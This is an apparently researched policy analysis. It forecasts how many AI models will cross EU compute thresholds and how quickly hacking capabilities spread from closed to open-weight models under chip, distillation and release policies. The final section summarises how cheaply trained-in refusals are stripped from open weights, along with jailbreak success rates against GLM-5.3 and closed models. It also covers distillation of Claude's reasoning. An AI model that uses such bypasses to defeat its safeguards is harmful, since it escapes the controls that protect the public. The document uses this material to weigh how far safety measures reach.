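They call this weighting subjective. Emberson later measured a rate closer to Dean's in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finding that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Changing the weights has a fairly small effect on the forecast. Giving Dean's rate nine-tenths of the weight lowers the median forecast for models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 from 165 to 150, while equal weights raise it to 195.

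Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of AI compute is used to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest runs finished models for customers, supports experiments or generates synthetic data. Nobody outside the companies knows the real split. In a model from Epoch AI, training's share is 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028. Kumar and Manning's paper includes a forecast based on those higher shares, but its table has the same numbers as the table for a test of a different assumption, so at least one must be wrong.

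**The spread over sizes.** In every year from 2017 to 2023, large models took most of the training compute, and the pattern was regular enough to write as a formula:

A = mᵏ

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the largest run that year, and A is the share of all training compute that went to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k was always close to 1. If k were exactly 1, models up to a tenth the size of the largest would use 10% of the compute, and models within a factor of ten of the largest would use the other 90%. The next tenfold band down would use 9%, and the one below that 0.9%.

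A program then draws models at random from each band until they account for all of the band's compute, and counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran the program 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

### The share that goes to the largest run

The formula gives sizes only relative to the largest run, so the forecast also needs the size of that run. Kumar and Manning express this size as a share of the year's total training compute. GPT-3 took 46% of the recorded total in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. For 2025 to 2028, they draw the share from a range of 5% to 50%, with a midpoint of about 16%. They favour the lower values because newer developers such as xAI and Mistral now compete to train the largest models.

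This share has a strong effect on the number of models. Suppose developers use 100 units of compute for training in a year, and 90 of them go to models within a factor of ten of the largest:

| Largest run | Range of sizes in the top band | Typical size | Models in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 5 to 50 | 15.8 | About 6 |
| 5 units | 0.5 to 5 | 1.58 | About 57 |

The typical size is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. The same compute can train ten times as many models if no single run uses much of it. When Kumar and Manning sampled the share uniformly from the whole range, which makes large values more common, their median forecast for the number of models passing 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 fell from 165 to 137.

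### The forecast to 2028

The table gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year. The last row counts only models released during that year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
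| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

These forecasts estimate how many models will pass a compute threshold, which is different from how many the law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and may not count video generators as general-purpose AI. But companies that modify a model could become subject to the rules, which would add to the total.

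### Why a fixed threshold fills up

The number of models above a fixed threshold rises every year, and by more each time, while the number near the largest run barely changes. Both results follow from how compute is divided among models of different sizes. When k is 1, each tenfold band gets a tenth as much compute as the band above it, but its models are a tenth the size, so every band contains about the same number of models.

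Suppose developers release 10 models in each tenfold band every year, and the largest run grows tenfold every two years:

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10²⁵ | Total above 10²⁵ | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 10²⁷ | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 25 | 70 | 10 |

In year 1 there is one band between the threshold and the largest run. By year 3 there are two, and all the models in both count. A relative threshold moves up with the largest run, so it always covers one band. With n models in each band, a largest run of M and a fixed threshold of T, the number of new models above the threshold is

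n × log₁₀(M ÷ T)

With 15 models per band and growth of 4.1-fold a year, the yearly number of new models above the threshold should rise by 15 × log₁₀(4.1), or about 9, each year. Kumar and Manning's medians for 10²⁵ FLOP are close to this, as they imply 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total therefore accelerates but does not grow exponentially, since it almost doubles in 2025 and rises by 41% in 2028.

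The number of models passing a lower threshold has already risen. Epoch AI found 11 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. That level of compute was roughly the frontier when GPT-3 came out, but it now includes models that are not considered advanced.

### The trouble with a relative threshold

A steady 15 models a year would be much easier to staff for, but a relative threshold depends on the size of the largest run, which can jump. Until February 2025, the largest run in Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI then released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have risen from 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released later that month with an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been well above the old threshold but below the new one. Kumar and Manning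 suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, which would delay such a jump but not make it smaller.

The regulator would also have to know how much compute the largest run used. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels that estimate speculative. Allowing for the error, a tenth of Grok 4's compute could be anything from 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A law could require developers to report their compute confidentially, but it would have to cover all developers, including those abroad.

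The choice of threshold also depends on why a model is risky, as Kumar and Manning acknowledge. A relative threshold covers the right models if the risk comes from capabilities that no earlier model had. But a model that is risky because it can help with a cyberattack stays risky after larger models appear, and a relative threshold would exempt new models of that size just as more developers became able to train them.

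### How well the method fits past years

Kumar and Manning also ran their model for 2020 to 2023 and compared its forecasts with the actual counts. They used three fixed thresholds and three relative ones in each year, and all 24 actual counts fell within the 90% ranges. For 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2023, the median forecast matched the actual count of 54. The forecasts for relative thresholds were less accurate. In 2021, developers released 19 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, about twice the median forecast of 9.

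This test is fairly easy to pass, although Kumar and Manning consider the result strong support for the forecast. They chose the range of k and the largest run's share using data from 2017 to 2023, so the model was in effect tested on data used to build it. In four of the comparisons, both the forecast and the real count were zero. If the ranges were the right width and the comparisons were independent, two or three of the 24 real counts should have fallen outside the ranges. None did, which suggests that the ranges are too wide for those years or that the test overlaps too much with the data used to build the model.

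### Epoch AI's projection

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead with the largest training run, calculating its compute from hardware cost, performance per dollar and training time. It then projected how many notable models developers would release each year and distributed them by size in the pattern seen since 2010.

The median of the three scenarios continues past trends, with the compute used in the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models growing 18% a year. The other two scenarios are meant as plausible extremes.

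| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Those with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI lowered its spending assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after calculating how much electricity the training would need. Even so, training in the aggressive scenario would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while most projections of the whole world's AI power demand that year are around 100 gigawatts.

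The two median forecasts are close at first. For the end of 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast 7 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and Epoch AI forecasts about 10. Their respective forecasts are 24 and 30 for the end of 2026, and 47 and 80 for the end of 2027. The gap widens partly because Epoch AI expects developers to release more models each year, while the number in Kumar and Manning's bands stays roughly constant. Since both teams took their trends from the same database, their early agreement adds little confidence in either forecast.

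Epoch AI's test on past data was harder than Kumar and Manning's because it withheld data from the later years. The method's forecasts of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. An error of 5 matters much more when ten models pass a threshold each year than when a hundred do. The test also extended the trend in compute directly, so it did not assess whether Epoch AI can forecast spending on hardware.

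### The forecasts against later counts

Epoch AI also lists the models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The list runs to mid-2025 and has 33 models. Another 22 are probably below the threshold but could be above it. The midpoint between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34, so the forecast was on course. But Epoch AI had already counted 30 models when the paper came out in April, so this comparison covers only a few months of actual prediction.

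Most of the 33 compute estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. One of the nine is for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI added it. Three of the speculative estimates are for video generators.

For at least seven models, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put two of those models above the threshold when their true compute was just below it, and errors like this would make the count too high. For one of them, Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the true figure of 7.9 × 10²⁴.

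The forecasts look worse at 10²⁶ FLOP. The list has only two models at that level, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 came later. Many of the closed models released since then have no published estimate, so the total for 2026 is unknown. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and both forecasts assume that leading developers will regularly exceed that threshold. If other companies' training runs are similar, the forecast total of 24 to 30 models by the end of 2026 is too high.

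Neither team modelled the likely reason, which is that algorithms are improving. Epoch AI notes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year, but left this out because nobody knows how it affects spending on training. Developers may train a stronger model with the same compute, as both forecasts in effect assume, or they may use the freed compute for experiments and for serving customers.

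The number of models could still reach the forecast levels, but later than predicted. In backslashN's LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large training run, due to begin in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is ten models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027.

### Models that the forecasts leave out

Both forecasts cover only models that Epoch AI would call notable. This makes little difference near the frontier, where almost every model costs enough or performs well enough to qualify, but it leaves out many models at lower compute levels. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, of which 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Its projections could therefore be too low by a factor of four or more for a threshold two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier.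 If training runs keep growing, 10²⁵ FLOP will be that far below the frontier before the end of the decade.

Epoch AI has also made its definition of "notable" stricter since Kumar and Manning wrote. At that time, any model that cost $1 million to train qualified, which included every model above 10²⁵ FLOP because they all cost far more than that. A future count of notable models could fall short of the forecasts only because fewer models qualify under the new definition.

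The forecasts exclude models derived from other models, as the database mostly does. Epoch AI counts even DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further.

Neither team forecasts open-weight models separately. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reported that almost half of the models above 10²³ FLOP had downloadable weights, and that most of these were below 10²⁴. Epoch AI's list for 10²⁵ FLOP does not label models by access, but at least four of its 33 models (12%) have published weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2, which xAI opened a year after release. Both models above 10²⁶ FLOP were closed at release. Most of the 81 models forecast to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be closed, unless open-weight developers start to train on a much larger scale.

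They may be about to pass the lower threshold in greater numbers. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Kimi K3 would have needed about 16 trillion tokens of training text to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek used only slightly less for V3 in 2024, so Kimi K3 has probably crossed the threshold. It would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

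## Forecasts of how fast capabilities spread under different policies

A rough forecast of when a particular capability will become downloadable starts from the day a closed model shows it and adds the time open-weight developers need to match it and publish. A count of models above a compute threshold can't provide this date. With a lag of seven months, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would reach open weights on 7 November 2026. Moonshot published a model at about that level on 4 November. Governments and companies can change some of the inputs to this forecast, but there is little evidence so far on how much any policy changes the date.

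### A sum with three terms

date in open weights = date a closed model shows the capability + matching time + publication delay

Matching time is how long an open-weight developer needs to build a model that performs as well as an earlier one. Publication delay is how long the developer then waits before releasing the weights. Moonshot planned a delay of at most 11 days for Kimi K3. A lag measured to the day the weights are released includes both matching time and publication delay.

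Several developers try to match a capability at once, and it becomes available when the first of them publishes. Suppose developer A would publish after six months, B after seven and C after ten. If a government makes A wait three more months, the capability appears only one month later, because B still publishes after seven. A policy that slows a single developer can therefore delay the capability by much less than it delays that developer.

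### Working the sum for Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April 2026. In AISI's tests, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. These estimates suggest three values to try for the lag.

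| Lag | Predicted date | Best evidence by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench; Mythos Preview had scored 57% |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, matched Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges |
| 10 months | 7 February 2027 | – |

The four-month forecast was too short, and the ten-month forecast was probably too long. The seven-month forecast was off by three days, though that precision is partly luck. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, and each model had only a few runs. The comparison also works for Mythos Preview because, as Epoch AI notes, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking.

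Less than five months after Mythos Preview, an open-weight model came close to it on ExploitBench, a test of browser exploits. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August and, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), reported a score of 54.4%. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57%. Z.ai's test set-up was probably similar to the British and American institutes', because its score for the older GLM-5.2, 24.4%, agrees with their 24%. But CAISI gave GLM-5.2 only 21% in the same report that gave Mythos Preview 57%, so the real gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may be a few points wider than the difference between their reported scores.

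GLM-5.3 was weaker at longer attacks. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks from the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, so if the two tests used the same scenarios, its average can't be above 23%. Epoch AI's broader cyber index also placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, which would put it level with the best models of February or earlier. The wait for something close to Mythos Preview therefore depended on the skill. It was a little under five months for an attacker who wanted help exploiting a known browser flaw, and about seven months for one who wanted a model to attack a whole network.

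### Whether a past lag carries over to a large jump

AISI cautioned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match jumps as large as April's. The lag stays constant only if open-weight developers speed up whenever closed developers do, but the open-weight developers could instead keep improving at their old pace.

Epoch AI's estimate of the jump shows how much this matters. It put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber capability. If open-weight models had simply followed that trend four to seven months behind, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level after

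7 + 4 = 11 months at the earliest, and 7 + 7 = 14 months at the latest

That would have been between March and June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about seven months, which favours the constant lag. But the 90% confidence interval for the size of the jump is 3 to 13 months, and a three-month jump plus a four-month lag would also give seven months.

There has been only one such jump to check, and competitors may have had help. OpenAI and Anthropic released other strong models to the public between April and November, so competitors could learn from those while Mythos Preview was restricted.

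### The trend line that reached zero on 3 December

A chart that circulated on Twitter in mid-2026 showed open-weight models closing in on the frontier. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, reproduced it from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin joked about how readers should spend the remaining six months.

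Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks from the same company. The average lag hardly changed over the whole period, at just under five months. Most of the apparent catching-up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other tests, the lag had grown moderately.

The prediction failed. On 3 December, Raschka's figures put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Amazon's Ergo, the newest notable open release that week, was 177 days behind. Closed models were also still advancing. Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built. Kimi K3.1 Pro had failed to complete AISI's hardest range, presumably the same one.

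Small changes in the data would have moved Dborin's date substantially. In yaroslavvb's independent analysis of the Intelligence Index, the lag is 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in late March 2027, almost four months after Dborin's date.

There is also reason to doubt that the lag would keep falling at a constant rate. Between those two points, it fell by 0.36 months each month, so open-weight developers were covering 1.36 months of closed progress every month. They can do that while they have stronger models to learn from and published research that shows which methods worked. As the lag approaches zero, both advantages shrink, and they have to make the discoveries themselves.

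### What each policy would change

| Policy | Term it would change |
|---|---|
| No new restriction | None |
| Controls on chips and remote access | Matching time |
| Limits on distillation | Matching time |
| Staggered release of closed models | Possibly matching time |
| Restrictions on using Chinese models | None directly |
| Support for American open-weight models | Matching time, if American models take the lead |
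| Delaying or withholding weights | Publication delay |

With no new restrictions, the best forecast is that the lag stays roughly the same, at about three to seven months on most measures. The United States was already restricting chip exports to China when researchers measured those lags, so the past record can't show what would happen without any restrictions.

Much of American policy also fit the baseline until recently. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October 2026, the US government had not imposed a blanket ban on these models. It also had not responded to allegations of large-scale distillation by adding their developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies.

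### Chips and rented computing power

Chinese developers could legally get around American chip controls by renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. The US Commerce Department wrote an interim final rule to close this loophole (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*). Since 19 November 2026, Chinese companies have needed a licence to rent large amounts of this computing power abroad.

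The rule has affected business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

None of this measures the rule's effect on models. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, so Chinese developers may have kept some of their rented chips through the autumn. Most of the training for a model released in November also took place before the rule existed.

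The available forecast comes from inside the industry. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has a reason to stress the harm, since it would like the rule relaxed, but its forecast can be checked against its release dates. It released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. Its next major model would be due around January 2027 at six-month intervals, or in July 2027 or later if the interval grows as forecast.

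A longer interval raises the average lag, which is roughly the lag at release plus half the interval, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days, or 2.1 months, behind at release on the Progress Index. If Moonshot alone set the open-weight record, the average lag would go from

2.1 + 6 ÷ 2 = 5.1 months to 2.1 + 12 ÷ 2 = 8.1 months

DeepSeek and Z.ai, which also held the open-weight record on Epoch AI's index in the first half of 2026, face the same rule as Moonshot, but American developers don't. Ergo was 5.8 months behind on 3 December, so the lag on that index could not have been much longer even if every Chinese company had stopped publishing before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

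Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. The effect of the US chip restrictions could also fade or reverse. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts told AFP the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up work on its own chips.

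Chinese developers also have restricted chips at home, and SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth have reached China. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is about a million chips. If one company controlled them all, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in under three hours, but no company does, and many of the chips are busy serving customers. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run finished models in overseas data centres, which would reduce the rule's effect on training.

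Matching time depends on more than computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese founders think a shortage of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. The measured lags are far shorter, which suggests that Chinese developers make up for much of the shortage in other ways.

### Limits on distillation

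One of those ways is distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. The review is good evidence that distillation is widespread, but it can't show how many months distillation saves.

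In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning through large volumes of requests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to prevent such extraction. According to Zhou, Anthropic's countermeasures include stopping users from editing a conversation's history, since such edits could help them extract the model's reasoning, and strengthening the isolation between older and newer models.

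The best evidence of an effect is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters that the company had planned to release in November. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said it missed that date partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The same person said the chip rule could push the launch from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names DeepSeek as another developer with stalled models.

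This is a delay to one model, the explanation comes from one person, and large training projects often run late for ordinary reasons. On 23 November Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which it developed from an older 750-billion-parameter model. According to the company, design changes make GLM-5.4 as capable as models of two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the flagship's delay may affect the lag less than it would seem to.

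The evidence from Kimi K3 is more ambiguous. US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says the model's weak hacking results support such allegations. Distillation could explain those results because closed models block many hacking requests, so their answers contain many examples of programming but few of attacks. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot had few hacking exercises to train on. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further and, about three months later, published the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was much better at hacking.

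Even a perfect barrier to distillation would protect only closed models. Once a developer publishes a strong open-weight model, every other developer can train on its output privately. Limits on distillation can therefore delay the first open release at a given capability level, but they do little to slow the developers who follow.

### Staggered release of closed models

A closed developer can release a new model to defenders before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This gives defenders a longer head start and could lengthen the time others take to match the capability by keeping competitors from querying the model. It does not change when the capability first exists.

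Some evidence suggests that defenders used the time. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April, when Mythos Preview came out, than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Epoch AI warns that a surge in spending may have caused the increase, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

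There is no sign that the restriction slowed competitors. An open-weight model roughly matched the restricted model in about seven months, which is within AISI's range for earlier publicly available models. The wait might have been shorter without the restriction, but competitors could still study OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was public and nearly as strong on many tests.

In *Model Panic*, the think tank R Street uses this case to question more broadly whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only affects who can get it easily. Some evidence supports this doubt, as the startup AISLE found that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and easier still than building a working attack.

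The US government imposed a much blunter restriction on 12 June, when it placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It had removed them by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The controls were in force too briefly to affect matching times measurably, but they gave competitors a sales argument. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the controls began and advertised it as free of borders, according to Lawfare, which sees this as a response to the restriction. The controls can explain the advertising and perhaps the timing, but not the model's development, which must have taken months.

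### Restrictions on using Chinese models

Some American politicians want to keep Chinese open-weight models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, as the House committee chairs proposed in November. Such rules could reduce the risks from hidden flaws or from dependence on a Chinese supplier. But they would not change any of the three terms of the sum, because Moonshot could still publish a model on the same day as it would have otherwise, and an attacker abroad could still download it whether or not an American hospital may use it.

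A much broader ban would run into practical problems. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. Cheung and Wang point out that the United States has no legal tools to regulate weights that are already public, and they think Beijing's support for open models exploits this gap.

Losing American hosts could have an indirect effect by leaving Moonshot with less money for its next model, since its licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would lose, and customers elsewhere might replace those hosts.

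Anthropic gives a different reason to look beyond such restrictions. It worries most that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI for military superiority or repression. It considers whether Chinese models have open weights, or whether American businesses use them, irrelevant to that risk, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. By that reasoning, limiting China's ability to train strong models matters more than limiting downloads. Someone mainly worried about criminals would reach a different conclusion, because criminals can only use models they can get.

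### Support for American open-weight models

Many companies and researchers would rather compete with Chinese open-weight models than restrict them. An industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open-weight models to open-source software, which underlies most of the internet and many military systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models.

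Legal protection or public money would probably lead to more American open-weight releases, but at first it might not change when capabilities become openly available. On the Progress Index, the American model Ergo was 175 days behind closed models, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. American developers would have to cut their lag by about 111 days to catch up with Kimi. Until then, support would mainly change which country's models people use.

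If American companies overtook Chinese companies, the lag would shrink and defenders would have less time to prepare. Supporters could reply that the US government can work more easily with an American developer, for example by testing a model before publication. That benefit is plausible, but it depends on the developer agreeing to delay release for testing.

### Delayed and withheld weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and the company wanted to strengthen its protections first. It missed its announced publication date and released the weights on 28 August. Z.ai had spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

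The measured effect on the sum is therefore 14 days. The extra protection seems to have achieved little, as Anthropic's researchers got past the published model's safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple techniques. The licence doesn't add much either, because it requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service to others, and almost no criminals meet those conditions.

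Even if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3 permanently, the effect would have been limited, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 68 days later. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least as good at developing exploits, which AISI's range results suggest but don't prove, withholding GLM-5.3 would have delayed the spread of that capability by at most about ten weeks. That delay might still have been useful, since security teams can fix many flaws in that time.

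A delay works better when all the leading developers have to observe it, and Beijing is best placed to require that. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). In a speech days later, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

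Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers could freely publish basic models, would need a security review for frontier models and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from February 2026, had already proposed tiered release for open-weight models in general, along with investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness.

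Beijing announced draft export controls in October. CNAS, in its commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, read them as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. But the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of models, without doing so now. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, which fits her reading better, though a final rule could still change that.

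If China kept its strongest models at home, Ergo's position suggests that the general lag would be about six months at first. The lag might grow later if American open-weight developers have been learning from Chinese models, or shrink if they gain the customers that Chinese developers lose.

### The next capability to time

Forecasters can now estimate when an open-weight model will beat AISI's hardest range by counting from 2 December 2026, when Kovacs reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so. The two models could probably beat it somewhat earlier, so estimates that count from the report will be slightly late.

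| Assumption | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of AISI's July estimate | 4 | 2 April 2027 |
| High end of AISI's July estimate | 7 | 2 July 2027 |
| Ahmed's upper figure for Chinese models | 9 | 2 September 2027 |
| Seven months, plus a six-month delay by every leading open-weight developer | 13 | 2 January 2028 |

Only the 4- and 7-month rows use measured lags. The 9-month row is a forecast about Chinese developers, and the delay in the last row is invented.

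A late result would not by itself prove that a policy had worked, since the range may be harder to master than earlier ones. Comparing American and Chinese developers would help identify the cause. American companies that publish open weights can still rent as many chips as they can afford, while Chinese companies can't. Closed developers' defences against distillation apply to both. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 and American open-weight models don't, the chip rule is a likely cause. If both fall behind, the defences against distillation or the difficulty of the range would be better explanations.

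## What growing numbers and a short lag mean for the reach of safety controls

Safety controls on closed models can keep a particular dangerous capability from the public for only about as long as open-weight developers take to match it. In hacking, that has been roughly four to seven months. The argument for this conclusion runs as follows:

1. Monitoring, classifiers and account bans work only while a developer controls access to the model.
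2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals that a developer trained into them.
3. Nobody can recall weights after publication.
4. Open-weight developers match closed models and publish the results within months.
5. Controls on closed models therefore hold back any given capability for only those months.

The controls still have some effect after that, because closed developers keep adding capabilities that no open-weight model has yet. At any given time, the controls cover the latest few months of progress. But rules on closed models alone can't permanently keep a particular skill, such as attacking a company network unaided, away from criminals.

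### How well the premises hold

GLM-5.3 shows that a model's published weights may not include all of its developer's safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and to monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training came with the weights.

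Removing a model's trained-in refusals is cheap. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for under $200. Sokhansanj also tested 20 models that other people had modified. These models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models, and the smaller ones sometimes complied as often as models several times their size.

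The argument also assumes that controls on closed models hold until an open-weight model catches up, and this is only partly true. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that skilled attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each has about a 7% chance of success, and at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. The developer of a closed model can ban the attacker's account long before the fiftieth attempt and then fix the weakness.

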